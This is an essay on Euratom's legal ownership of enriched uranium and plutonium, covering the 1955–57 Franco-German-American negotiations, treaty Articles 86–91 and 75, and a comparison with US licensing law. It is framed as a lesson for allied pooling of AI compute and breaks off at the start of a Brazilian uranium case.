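# Euratom's ownership of fissile material and its Supply Agency, and what they suggest for AI compute shared among allies

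## What is Euratom, and what can it mean to own nuclear material?

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is an international organisation for civil nuclear energy. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands (the Six) signed its founding treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1958. Its members today are the member states of the European Union, and the Union's institutions run it, but it remains legally separate from the Union.

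Much of Euratom's work is funding research, setting radiation standards and inspecting nuclear sites. It also owns the enriched uranium that a French or Finnish power company buys for its reactor, although the company has an unlimited right to use it up. The same goes for the plutonium that forms in the reactor. Allied governments that wanted to hold AI chips in common would have to decide, as Euratom's six founding members did, which parts of ownership to pool and which to leave with the user.

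### From ore to fuel, and from fuel to bombs

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element whose atoms differ in weight. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which produces most of the energy. When a slow neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases heat and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow out of control in about a millionth of a second.

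A few types of reactor run on natural uranium, but most need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by turning the uranium into a gas and sorting the molecules by weight over many stages. Plants in the 1950s pumped the gas through porous barriers, and modern ones spin it in centrifuges. The plant produces a small stream of enriched uranium and a large stream of depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

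The same kind of plant that enriches uranium to 5 per cent can reach the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers want if its operator runs the material through more stages. Most of the work comes early, because enrichment means removing uranium-238 and most of it is removed early on. An enricher who has reached 4 per cent has already done roughly two-thirds of the separation work needed for 90 per cent.

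Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors, where some of the neutrons strike uranium-238 and turn it, after two quick radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which splits about as readily as uranium-235. Fuel that has spent a few years in an ordinary power reactor contains around 1 per cent plutonium. To get it out, a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically from the leftover uranium and the waste. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so nobody has to sort isotopes. The operator can then make new fuel with it. A government can also make a bomb with a few kilograms of it. (Thorium behaves similarly: neutrons turn it into uranium-233, another isotope that will sustain a chain reaction.)

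This makes nuclear fuel more awkward to own than land or a machine. Using it in a reactor consumes part of it and creates plutonium, which is more dangerous than the original fuel. Any ownership rule has to settle who owns the plutonium.

### Where the treaty draws its line

Euratom's founders drew the legal line between source materials and special fissile materials at the enrichment plant and the reactor. Article 197 of the text in force, EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), defines both terms. Source materials are natural uranium, uranium with less uranium-235 than normal, and thorium, whether as metal, alloy, chemical compound or concentrate. Special fissile materials are enriched uranium, plutonium-239, uranium-233, and anything else containing uranium-235 or either of the other two isotopes. Natural uranium always contains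 a little uranium-235 and would fall under that last phrase, so the drafters explicitly excluded source materials.

The test for "enriched" is a comparison of ratios. A batch qualifies when

(uranium-235 + uranium-233) ÷ uranium-238 > the natural ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238,

and the natural ratio is about 0.007. There is no threshold above that. Uranium at 1 per cent, ordinary reactor fuel at 4 per cent and weapon material at 90 per cent all fall into one legal class, and the Community owns all of them as long as they are subject to its safeguards, the system of accounts and inspections that checks whether anyone has diverted material. Safeguards do not reach material that a state is processing for defence, so the Community's ownership is in effect a civil one.

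The Council, in which the member governments sit, may also add other fissile materials to the definition by a qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission. A government could therefore be outvoted on whether a new substance becomes Community property. Changing the ownership rules themselves requires a unanimous Council.

### Six governments and a separate owner

The owner, the Community, is a legal person under Articles 184 and 185. It can acquire and dispose of property in every member state and go to court, with the Commission acting for it. The Six did not divide the plutonium into national shares, and no government is a part-owner in the way a shareholder is.

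Mathijsen, in *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom*, described the machinery in 1961, when he was a legal adviser to the Community. It had four institutions:

- The Commission was the central executive, with the task of carrying out the treaty.
- The Council of Ministers consisted of representatives of the governments, and it shared the power to legislate with the Commission.
- The Court of Justice could annul binding acts of the Commission and the Council.
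- The Parliamentary Assembly discussed the Community's annual report and could force the members of the Commission to resign by a motion of censure.

Regulations and decisions from Euratom's Commission and Council could bind companies and individuals without a national law in between. Euratom had the same six members as the Coal and Steel Community and the European Economic Community. The three came to share their main institutions under a later Merger Treaty, and today's European Parliament, Council, Commission and Court of Justice serve both Euratom and the Union.

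Legal authority did not always get the Commission what it wanted. Mathijsen gave the example of the research centre at Ispra in northern Italy, which the Commission had the power and the money to take over. It signed an agreement with the Italian government in July 1959, but waited a year for the Italian parliament to ratify it. The Community issued its basic standards on radiation protection in 1959, but by June 1961 only Germany had passed the laws needed to comply with them.

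Article 2 gives the Community eight tasks. Five are about promoting an industry and keeping it safe: research, health standards, investment, a common market in nuclear equipment, and relations with other countries. The other three concern the material itself. The Community must ensure that all users receive "a regular and equitable supply of ores and nuclear fuels", ensure through supervision that nobody diverts material from its intended purpose, and "exercise the right of ownership conferred upon it with respect to special fissile materials".

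The ownership task is odd because it is a duty to use a right, with no stated purpose. Supply and supervision are recognisable goals in themselves, but one can read ownership as a means to either of them or to something else, and the wording of Article 2 does not settle which.

### Taking ownership apart

Lawyers often treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights that the same person usually holds. Someone who owns a bicycle outright may keep it, ride it, lend it, or sell it and keep the money, and bears the loss if it rusts. Someone who leases a car may possess and use it, but the leasing company holds title, meaning legal ownership. The parties can divide the remaining rights and risks as they like. For example, the driver could bear the risk of damage and the company the risk of a falling resale price, or the other way round.

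So "the Community owns the plutonium" is incomplete without saying which rights go with the title. American law had already separated title to nuclear material from possession of it by the time the Six negotiated. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made all fissionable material in the country the property of a new federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission could let a private producer keep possession of the material, but nobody else could hold title. It was also the sole owner of any plant able to produce enough material for a bomb.

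With the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the U.S. Congress began allowing private companies to own nuclear plants under licence, but it kept nuclear material in government ownership. Congress found that U.S. title to the material was "essential to the common defense and security" while the material was in the country. Companies received fuel under licences whose conditions divided the rights of ownership as follows.

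| Right | What it means for a batch of fuel | Who had it under the 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Being the legal owner | The government, at all times |
| Possession | Keeping the fuel on one's own site | The licensee, for the period of the licence |
| Use | Burning it in a reactor | The licensee, within the terms of the licence |
| Sale | Passing it to someone else | The government; a licensee needed its authority for any transfer |
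| Profit | Earning money from the material | The government charged commercial users; anyone who lawfully produced new material received a "fair price" |
| Risk | Paying when something goes wrong | The licensee, who had to hold the government harmless for damage from possession or use |
| Exclusion | Refusing the fuel to others, or taking it back | The government, which could not supply anyone whose use it found harmful to defence, and which had a right of recapture |

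This was a strong form of public ownership. Like a tenant, the licensee had no right in the material beyond what the licence defined, and it paid both for using the fuel and for what its reactor consumed. The plutonium problem was simple to resolve because new material belonged to the government from the moment it existed, and the government paid the producer for making it.

Brush, a lawyer at the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out in the 1973 article *Permanence of Powers* that private Americans could make supply agreements among themselves even while the government had title to the material. In Euratom, the power to conclude supply contracts belongs to the Supply Agency, a Community body. Control over contracts is therefore another right that can be separate from title, and in 1958 the Community had it, at least on paper, while the American government did not.

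Mandatory government title in the United States lasted eighteen years. When President Johnson signed the law ending it on 26 August 1964, he called the requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*). The law extinguished titles the government held solely because of the old rule, but not those it had acquired through other transactions. The change to private fuel took nearly a decade. Under provisions now in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Atomic Energy Commission could supply power-reactor operators only by sale after the end of 1970 and had to end their remaining leases by 30 June 1973.

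Congress kept control of nuclear material when it allowed private ownership. Section 20 of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) said that nothing in the law diminished the government's existing authority to regulate the material or to attach guarantees and safeguards to exports. A company that owned its fuel still needed a licence to possess it. Within a decade, Congress had gone from calling title essential to security to treating licences and inspection as enough. This is good evidence that a state can control nuclear material without owning it. It is weaker evidence that an organisation like Euratom could do the same, because Euratom has no police of its own and its members are governments, some of them with weapons programmes.

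The other model of public ownership proposed before 1957 was international and went much further. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the US State Department that inspection alone could not restrain governments that ran their own dangerous plants. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, tied to the United Nations, that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and production plants, and lease fuel to nations in a form thought unsuitable for bombs. Any rival mine or plant would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. The United States put a version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban on bombs first and national ownership of nuclear facilities. *Disarmament and Atomic Control* (Freeman and Yaker, 1958) judged that the arms race, nuclear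 stockpiles and mutual distrust had since made international ownership obsolete. In 1957 the Six agreed to far narrower public ownership, with common title to special fissile material but the ownership of mines, enrichment plants and reactors left to each member state's law.

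## Why did six governments agree to common ownership in 1957?

At a conference in Paris on 19 and 20 February 1957, five weeks before they signed the treaty, the Six decided who would own the plutonium. France and West Germany had agreed on the rest of the nuclear supply system the previous November but had left ownership open. The French government wanted Euratom to be the owner, which the West German government had resisted for more than a year. The United States was not a party to the talks, but the Six expected to buy most of their enriched uranium from it.

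*The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (Skogmar, 1999) treats the outcome as a deal between the United States, France and West Germany, with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in supporting roles. Britain joined the early talks and withdrew in November 1955.

### What France and West Germany wanted

In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty for a joint European army, partly because influential people in Paris thought it would rule out French nuclear weapons. The Western allies then rearmed West Germany through NATO and a looser defence pact, the Western European Union. In return Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The same settlement ended the occupation-era ban on significant German nuclear work. West Germany could now build a civil nuclear industry,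 though it was about ten years behind and had no uranium of its own.

Jean Monnet, the Frenchman who headed the Coal and Steel Community, wanted the next step in European integration to be a purely peaceful atomic community. He thought governments would accept it because the field was promising and nobody had a vested interest in it yet. But the French atomic energy authority, the CEA, already had an interest to protect, because it was preparing for a weapons programme and wanted an enrichment plant. It asked Britain for the technology, but Britain refused in February 1955 because the Americans objected. The CEA softened its opposition to a European scheme only after that refusal.

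The French foreign ministry worried instead that West Germany and the United States would cooperate on nuclear energy at France's expense. Segers's article *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica*, based on French, German and American archives, quotes an internal French note of 14 April 1955 that gave two reasons for a European association. In the long run, it could keep Germany from pursuing atomic energy on its own. In the short run, limited cooperation on things like isotope separation could benefit industry in both countries.

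The foreign ministers of the Six met at Messina in Sicily on 1 and 2 June 1955. France pushed for atomic cooperation, while West Germany and the Benelux countries pushed for a common market. The ministers assigned a committee under Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, to study both. From then on, each project's success depended partly on the other's.

In the committee, the French delegation argued for a monopoly over the supply of nuclear material. They said it would guarantee everyone access without discrimination, make it possible to control how they used the material, and give Euratom a weight in nuclear matters comparable to that of the United States and the Soviet Union. They also argued that without effective control, the Americans would either refuse to cooperate or impose controls of their own. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, a summary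 by a research centre that publishes documents on European integration, reports these arguments and adds that France above all wanted to prevent an independent German atomic industry and to secure enough cheap material for its own plants.

German industry and the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, saw the monopoly as French state planning. They credited the free market with their country's recovery, and expected to learn more from American and British companies than from French ones. Franz Josef Strauss, who became minister for atomic affairs in October 1955, argued for keeping nuclear material in private hands. According to Skogmar, he admitted in private that he also wanted to keep open the option of a German nuclear weapon. Adenauer overruled much of this opposition because he thought nuclear cooperation was crucial to relations with France.

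However, there was no free market in nuclear fuel. De Geer (1956), in *European organisation in the field of atomic energy*, a report to the Council of Europe's assembly, explained that an agency controlled by the United States and Britain had contracts for 90 per cent of the output of the big uranium mine in the Belgian Congo. Continental Europe depended entirely on the same two governments for enriched uranium, which they sold only under agreements with strict controls. De Geer did not expect this to change, but he saw no shortage and thought the supply outlook fairly bright. For German companies, the alternative to a European monopoly was to deal directly with the American government, which could well have been the better deal.

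### Leasing instead of ownership

In its November 1955 report, the subcommittee on nuclear energy, led by Louis Armand of the CEA, proposed a common enrichment plant and a supply agency with monopoly rights. The German delegation refused to vote for the report.

Common ownership became a public demand on 18 January 1956, when Monnet's new Action Committee, a group of party and trade union leaders from the six countries, called for an organisation that would own nuclear fuels and have a monopoly on buying them. The committee also wanted Euratom to be used only for peaceful purposes. Together, the two demands would have ruled out a national bomb for any of the six, including France.

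In April 1956 Spaak's committee proposed to the governments that Euratom be the first buyer of all fissile material that members produced, and that users have to buy from Euratom. The Germans obtained an exception that let users buy abroad if Euratom could not meet their needs. France and Belgium had the only known uranium deposits, and the Germans feared unfair treatment in a shortage. France had pressed for permanent Euratom ownership, but the committee outlined a system of leasing instead.

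Leasing was compatible with common ownership, since a lessor keeps title, and Monnet's plan combined the two. In a meeting recorded in the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Paris, April 28, 1956* (1956), he proposed that the United States sell material to Euratom, which would lease it to public and private users. If a user diverted material, Euratom could take the user to a European court whose decisions would bind national courts. The plan closely resembled the American licensing system of the time, with Euratom in place of the US government.

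Skogmar reports that the Germans disliked Euratom's permanent ownership because they saw it as a way for France to control German nuclear activity, through both legitimate inspection and industrial espionage. They suspected that France would examine German plants while hiding its own technology by labelling it military, so they argued that inspectors should see military sites as well as civil ones.

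The foreign ministers met in Venice on 29 and 30 May 1956 and accepted Spaak's report as the basis for negotiating two treaties, one for Euratom and one for the common market. West Germany still opposed the monopoly.

### What Washington asked for

President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted Euratom mainly because it would tie West Germany to the West. They also expected a common authority to police plutonium better than six national ones would. They tried to stay in the background because heavy American pressure for a European army had backfired.

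German officials asked for some of the American pressure on Bonn. In September 1955 the German foreign minister, Heinrich von Brentano, told Dulles that a clear American statement in favour of a European atomic community would help. The next month Carl Friedrich Ophüls, the German ambassador in Brussels, asked the State Department to stress that a bilateral agreement with the United States would bring no advantage over Euratom. Within days the Americans made clear in a secret note to Brentano and Strauss that they did not welcome German resistance to the monopoly.

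The United States had decided not to share enrichment technology but was willing to sell enriched uranium. In February 1956 Eisenhower announced that 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 would be available for power and research abroad. Two months later, the US Atomic Energy Commission suggested in a study that up to half of it might go to Euratom.

The clearest American statement on ownership came just before the Venice meeting, in a telegram of 24 May 1956 to US embassies that Skogmar quotes at length. The State Department wanted Euratom either to own the fuel or to have authority over it "as complete as if Euratom owned fuel". It objected to letting members buy outside Euratom in some circumstances, which it thought would undermine the central idea. It warned that the United States might have trouble cooperating substantially with Euratom if the Six fell short on these points. In Skogmar's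 reading, control of fuel was the only issue on which the United States made its cooperation conditional. Embassies passed the message on, and CVCE's *Note au dossier "Euratom"* (1956) records an American diplomat briefing two Luxembourg officials on 25 May.

The American condition for supplying fissile material was control, and common ownership was one way to satisfy it. The two were easily confused. In October 1956 the American ambassador in Bonn reported that Adenauer had taken note of US views on "the necessity of government ownership of fissionable materials". Yet on 8 February 1957, when Spaak went to Washington to check that the draft treaty would cause no difficulty, Dulles said only that his government "would certainly be happier" with common ownership. Gerard Smith, his adviser on atomic energy, acknowledged that the United States had never made it an indispensable condition. Segers's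 article describes exclusive ownership as an American condition for supplying fissile material, but also reports Smith's statement. The May telegram is the better guide because it is the formal position that the Americans sent to all six governments, and Smith's answer is consistent with it.

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and was no relation to the German minister, had a more commercial concern. He told Monnet at the April meeting that ownership in Europe had to be considered alongside US policy, because the United States could not put European industry in a better position than its own. American companies could not own their nuclear fuel in 1956, so he presumably meant that European companies should not own American fuel either. He also asked whether Euratom would socialise the industry. Monnet said it would not, because Euratom could not affect national property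 laws or the balance between public and private companies.

American officials consistently presented Euratom as the more generous route. Lewis Strauss said the United States would probably make more material and information available through Euratom than bilaterally in the near future. In March 1956 Dulles had promised a real community "substantially greater resources" than its members could get separately. According to a record of an undated meeting, hosted by ICAAD, Willard Libby, another member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that bilateral agreements should not be so attractive that countries preferred them to joining a regional group.

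But Dulles would not suspend the bilateral talks, despite Monnet's pleas. In February 1956 René Mayer, Monnet's French successor at the Coal and Steel Community, told Dulles that the key to Euratom was an American refusal to make a separate agreement with the Germans. Dulles replied that he could not tell the Germans that he would refuse one until the other five countries had committed themselves. The United States signed an agreement with France in June while, according to Segers, it let the German talks drag on. Skogmar thinks the possibility of a separate deal put indirect pressure on France and West Germany, since each feared that the other would get one.

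### The French bomb and the ownership clause

Under Monnet's version of common ownership, Euratom would have owned all the plutonium and could have released it only for peaceful purposes, so France could not lawfully have used the output of its own reactors in a weapon. Antoine Pinay, the French foreign minister, warned Spaak in September 1955 that France would not give up military uses and that its parliament would reject any treaty requiring it to. The American ambassador in Paris gave the same warning in February 1956 and added that any sign of American support for a French renunciation would end the project.

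On 26 April 1956 Spaak proposed a compromise in which members would hold no bomb tests for five years, after which Euratom would vote on whether they regained the right to make weapons. This restricted France little, because French engineers needed about five years to build a bomb anyway, but the French parliament still disliked it. In July Prime Minister Guy Mollet assured the deputies that Euratom would not obstruct the military programme in any way, and that no test could take place before January 1961. They endorsed Euratom by 332 votes to 181, and a moratorium clause was no longer needed.

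The Americans had looked to Euratom's ownership for assurance that the material they supplied would be used peacefully. But one member would now be making weapons, and the Community could also obtain material from its own plants or from other suppliers. Ownership alone could not provide that assurance, so it would have to come from a separate agreement between the United States and Euratom.

The negotiators also faced the question of whether Euratom would own the plutonium in a French warhead, which they avoided by keeping defence outside the system. In the autumn of 1956 Adenauer accepted that France could do the research needed for an explosion in four years, and the Six later agreed to exempt members' defence sectors from inspection. Skogmar describes this as German acceptance of unequal inspection rights. Euratom could inspect the whole German nuclear industry, but only the part of the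 French one that France chose to call civil.

### From the November bargain to the February compromise

By late September 1956, according to a note by Monnet's aide Max Kohnstamm, every delegation except the German one supported both the supply system and Euratom's ownership. Franz Etzel, the German vice-president of the Coal and Steel Community's executive, used the note to urge Adenauer to adopt the French position on both. The cabinet moved only partway. At the beginning of November it accepted the supply monopoly on condition that members review it after four years and continue it only by a qualified majority, and that users be free to buy elsewhere if Euratom could not deliver or charged abusive prices.

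Adenauer met Mollet in Paris on 6 November 1956, in the middle of the Suez crisis. British and French troops were in Egypt, the Soviet prime minister had threatened both countries, and Eisenhower was pressing them to stop. Reports of an American plan to cut troops in Europe had already alarmed Adenauer, and he told Mollet that Western Europe had to unite. The two leaders quickly approved compromises that their officials had prepared. They kept the monopoly, with a weaker version of the German review and exceptions for failed deliveries and abusive terms. France promised to work to complete both treaties at the same time. Adenauer did not agree to finance the common enrichment plant that France had long wanted, and the French decided to build one themselves.

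The State Department had said in May that these exceptions would strike at the heart of Euratom, but the United States kept supporting the project. This suggests that it had less control over the details, or cared less about them, than its telegrams imply.

A week later Mollet wrote to Adenauer, urging him to accept ownership on the American model. France argued that this would secure deliveries of American material. Adenauer did not reply for two months.

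Meanwhile France overreached. On 13 and 14 December 1956, at a meeting of the heads of delegation, it asked for a guarantee of preferential supplies of fissile material for ten years to meet the needs of its existing nuclear programme. This was an open exception to the equality between members that France had given as a reason for the monopoly in the first place. The others objected, West Germany most of all. France answered that Euratom's ownership and monopoly were fundamental and not negotiable, and then, according to CVCE, offered three exceptions to the monopoly to break the deadlock. A member could buy from a country outside the Community if Euratom's supplies

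- were too small,
- cost too much, or
- came on terms different from those on the world market.

France gave up little with this offer, since the Germans had obtained much the same exceptions in November, and one of them was already in Spaak's report. The offer also did not address ownership, the point still in dispute.

Adenauer finally answered Mollet on 14 January 1957. He recognised that Euratom would have to buy a lot of material from the United States and that the Americans might prefer the Community to have title. But he thought the Six should try together to persuade Washington that it made no difference whether Euratom held title. He was asking the French to test their best argument on the Americans, and Spaak in effect did so during his visit on 8 February. The Americans preferred common ownership but did not require it.

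CVCE's *Memorandum on the ownership of fissile material in Euratom* (1957) records that the secretariat of the conference's Euratom group was also working on the problem at this time, and analysed the conditions for such ownership on 1 February. The Council's archive keeps the memorandum in a file mainly about the military use of nuclear energy, which is modest evidence that the conference's officials also connected ownership with weapons.

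The heads of government settled the question of ownership at the Paris conference of 19 and 20 February. Adenauer intervened personally and accepted common ownership despite criticism from his cabinet and German industry. In return, the Six limited Community ownership to special fissile materials, which excluded natural uranium. Adenauer also obtained a clause giving states and companies an unlimited right to use and consume what the Community owned, subject only to safety considerations.

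The line they drew suited the American, German and French governments fairly well. In 1957 the Six had no enrichment plant, so they expected almost all their special fissile material to be enriched uranium from the United States or plutonium from their own reactors, most of it French. The Americans got Community ownership of the material that mattered most for weapons. German companies could own natural uranium and use enriched uranium much as if it were theirs. France got the principle it had called fundamental, and its weapons programme kept its plutonium.

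### Was ownership a disguise for restraining Germany?

There is good evidence that France wanted to restrain Germany. This aim is explicit in the note of April 1955, and CVCE gives the same motive in its summary, though it cites no sources for it. Skogmar goes further and concludes that Euratom turned out to be less a project of European integration than a way to keep West Germany from having nuclear weapons.

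France's aim of restraining Germany was hardly a secret, so "disguise" is the wrong word. German ministers complained about French control during the negotiations, and Dulles openly told Brentano that a community would help control weapon-grade material produced in civil reactors. It is also doubtful that ownership was the means of restraint. The French note concerned an association, and the passage Segers quotes does not mention title. Segers thinks a supply monopoly would largely have given France control over the German nuclear sector. West Germany accepted that monopoly in November 1956, along with inspection, without conceding ownership. France then had most of what it needed to restrain Germany, so its further insistence on title fits better with its stated wish to secure American supplies.

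Adenauer's own views are the strongest evidence against the claim. On 5 October 1956 Franz Josef Strauss told the cabinet that Euratom was more a sacrifice than an advantage for West Germany. Adenauer disagreed and said he wanted to use Euratom to gain the ability to make nuclear weapons as quickly as possible. French ministers had encouraged this thinking in September by linking Euratom to Franco-German cooperation on arms, and one had suggested that Germany might have to have atomic weapons if the political situation required it. Adenauer may have exaggerated to win over a sceptical cabinet. But he saw Euratom as a possible route to a bomb and wrote three months later that title made no difference, so he did not regard common ownership as an obstacle.

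West Germany agreed less because it believed in the clause than because Adenauer wanted the common market treaty and a united Western Europe. France had wanted to settle Euratom first and had resisted linking the two projects, but West Germany and France's other partners insisted on the link. Mollet conceded it in November 1956, so a failure over Euratom could have endangered the common market as well. In January 1957 the American embassy in Bonn reported that the Germans were still not persuaded that the supply monopoly was in their interest, and that Adenauer had conceded it for political reasons. Six weeks later he conceded common ownership too, after making sure that German companies would lose very little by it.

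## What does the Community own, and what is left to the holder?

The Six wrote their February 1957 compromise into Chapter 8 of the treaty, Articles 86 to 91. The Community owns enriched uranium and plutonium, but the company or government that holds the material has nearly all the other rights of an owner. The chapter leaves some basic points open. In a case that reached the European Court of Justice in 2004, a German court asked whether anyone but the Community could own such material under German law. The Court ruled in 2006 without answering that question.

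### Title and use

Article 86 of the consolidated treaty makes special fissile materials "the property of the Community". The right covers whatever a member state, person or undertaking produces or imports, as long as the material is subject to safeguards. An undertaking is a company or other body that works in the nuclear field in the member states. The Community does not have to pay first, register the material or take delivery. Vassanelli (1969), in the American law review article *Euratom*, points out that it becomes the owner at the moment of production or import, even if it does not know that the material exists.

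The Community owns fissile material only if it is under safeguards, so it has no title to material in a weapons programme. Safeguards also cover material the Community does not own, since inspectors check natural uranium, which companies own under national law.

Article 87 gives holders "the unlimited right of use and consumption" of special fissile materials that have "properly come into their possession". The right has no expiry date, and holders pay no rent and need not return anything. These rights are much broader than those American licensees had under the 1954 Atomic Energy Act.

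The word "consumption" is important because continental European law already had a way to separate title from use, the usufruct, which suited nuclear fuel badly. Under a usufruct, one person uses another's property and eventually returns it. Article 587 of the French Civil Code lets the user consume things such as grain or money, but the user must later return the same quantity and quality, or the value. A Euratom holder that burns its fuel owes the Community neither replacement fuel nor its value.

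Article 87 makes the holder's right subject to the holder's obligations under the treaty, including those on safeguards, health and safety, and the Agency's right of option. That option lets the Agency acquire material produced in the member states before others may. The word "properly" presumably excludes thieves and buyers who evaded the Agency, though the chapter does not define it.

Plutonium producers have somewhat less freedom than the word "unlimited" suggests. Under Article 62, a producer keeps possession of the special fissile material it makes and may use it within the limits of its own needs or pass it to certain connected companies. It needs the Agency's authorisation to store the material.

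Articles 88 and 89 set up an account for the value of the material. Under Article 90, the Council can adjust the ownership rules "where new circumstances so require", but only unanimously, on a proposal from the Commission and after consulting the European Parliament. The Commission must examine any member state's request for a change. Amending the supply chapter also requires unanimity, but that chapter included a review after seven years. The ownership chapter has no review date, so common ownership continues until every government agrees to change it.

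Article 91 leaves ownership of everything else to the law of each member state. A French company's reactor, its natural uranium and the depleted uranium left over from enrichment all fall under French law.

### An account that usually comes to zero

A company that has just paid for fuel could fairly complain if the Community took title to it for nothing. The drafters therefore treated the Community as owing the company the fuel's value, then cancelled the debt because the company keeps the fuel. Under Article 88, the Agency must record both steps in a Special Fissile Materials Financial Account that it keeps in the Community's name.

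In an example with invented figures, a company that generates electricity imports enriched uranium worth €60 million, and the fuel later produces plutonium worth €1 million.

| Event | Rule | Community | Utility | Who owes whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The utility imports the fuel, and the Community becomes its owner | Article 89(1)(b) | Debit €60m | Credit €60m | The Community owes the utility €60m |
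| The Community leaves the fuel with the utility | Article 89(1)(a) | Credit €60m | Debit €60m | Nobody owes anything |
| The fuel loses its value in the reactor | Article 89(2) | No loss | Bears the whole loss | Nobody owes anything |
| The reactor produces plutonium, and the Community becomes its owner | Article 89(1)(b) | Debit €1m | Credit €1m | The Community owes the utility €1m |
| The Agency does not take up its option on the plutonium | Article 62(3), applying Article 89(1)(a) | Credit €1m | Debit €1m | Nobody owes anything |

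The import and the decision to leave the fuel with the utility happen at practically the same time, so the utility never has to claim its €60 million. It has paid its supplier, has the fuel, and will bear the loss in value as the fuel burns. Its financial position is the same as if it owned the fuel outright.

The account also allows for price changes. Suppose the fuel's market value rises to €75 million while it is in storage, and the utility then returns it to the Community. Article 89(1)(b) credits the utility with the value of the returned material. Since Article 89(2) assigns any gain or loss to the holder, the sensible reading is that the credit should be the value on the day of return, €75 million, which would give the utility a gain of €15 million. If the value had fallen to €40 million, the utility would receive €40 million and lose €20 million. In both cases the Community would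 pay what the fuel was worth when it was returned.

Money would change hands when material moved from one holder to another through the Agency. If the Agency exercised its option on the €1 million of plutonium and supplied it to a second utility, the Community would owe the producer €1 million and the second utility would owe the Community the same amount. The Community would act as a clearing house between the two. Under Article 89(3), the creditor could ask for payment immediately. The Agency can also buy on its own account, in which case Article 89(4) treats it like any other undertaking. Vassanelli mistakenly writes that the Agency holds title to the material in the Community. The Community is the owner, and the Agency is a separate legal person.

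It is unclear whether the Agency ever kept the account in this form. Vassanelli mentions the accounts "used in business transactions involving nuclear materials", which sounds like a description of practice, but he takes the details from a 1958 commentary on the treaty. The treaty took effect that year, so the commentary can describe the rules but hardly how the Agency applied them. The Agency must keep the account, but as long as holders keep their fuel, each pair of entries cancels out, and the Agency could leave them all blank without changing what anyone owed.

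### Sorting the rights

The American licences of the 1950s divided the rights of ownership between a government and a company. Chapters 6 and 8 of the Euratom treaty divide the same rights as follows:

| Right | The Community or its Agency | The holder |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The Community has it for as long as the chapter applies to the material | None |
| Possession | The Agency can acquire newly produced material through its option | Keeps the material otherwise |
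| Use | Sets conditions on safeguards and safety | Unlimited, including using the material up |
| Sale | The Agency concludes the supply contract, and any export must go through it | Can pass on the right of use, but not title |
| Profit | None | Any rise in value |
| Risk | None | Any fall in value, including from burning the fuel |
| Exclusion | The Commission can withdraw material after a breach of safeguards | Can keep the material from everyone else |

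Vassanelli says that holders cannot transfer ownership of special fissile materials, and that this gives Euratom a legal monopoly on selling them. Yet European utilities do trade enriched uranium. Article 57 of the treaty resolves the conflict. The Agency's option lets it acquire ownership of natural uranium, but for material that the Community already owns, it acquires "rights to use and consume". The drafters therefore saw these rights as something one party could buy from another while the Community kept title.

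Industry language does not always distinguish between ownership and the right to use material. In a May 2006 presentation, the Euratom Supply Agency (2006) gave "transfer of ownership, exchange or loan" as examples of supplying nuclear materials. Ownership of natural uranium can be transferred, but when one European utility sells enriched uranium to another, the buyer gets the right to use it and the Community remains the owner.

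Article 83, part of the safeguards chapter, lets the Commission withdraw material from a company that breaks the safeguards rules. This power also covers natural uranium. So the Community's strongest power over a holder does not depend on ownership.

### Processing for other people

A utility rarely buys enriched uranium as a finished product. It usually buys natural uranium, sends it to an enrichment company and pays for the work, rather as a farmer might pay a miller to grind grain. If each delivery counted as a supply, the Agency would have to conclude a contract every time uranium went to a plant and came back. Article 75 exempts three arrangements from the supply rules:

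- Companies in the Community process material for one another and return it.
- A foreign company processes a Community customer's material abroad and returns it.
- A Community company processes a foreign customer's material and returns it to the customer, or to someone else outside the Community whom the customer names.

The companies must still notify the Agency of any such contract and, once they have signed it, of the quantities involved. The Commission can stop processing abroad if it thinks the work would be inefficient or unsafe, or would lose material the Community needs. Safeguards apply to all the material while it is in a member state.

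Article 75(c) also exempts foreign customers' material from the ownership chapter. If a Japanese utility sends uranium to a German plant and receives it back enriched, the Community never owns it, although inspectors can check it throughout. Without this rule, a foreign government or company would have lost title to its fuel by hiring a European enricher, and might well have hired an American or Russian one instead.

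Europe's enrichment business was growing by the time the Court of Justice had to interpret the article. According to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2006* (2007), Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, was expanding all three of its European sites, and construction of a new centrifuge plant had started in France.

### The Brazilian uranium

A bankruptcy led to the test of Article 75. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International described the background in 2006. Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), which obtains fuel for Brazil's nuclear power stations, had a long-standing contract with Urenco. In 1984 Urenco delivered enriched uranium to INB. INB left the uranium in Germany and paid the engineering company Siemens to store it, first at Hanau and later at Lingen.

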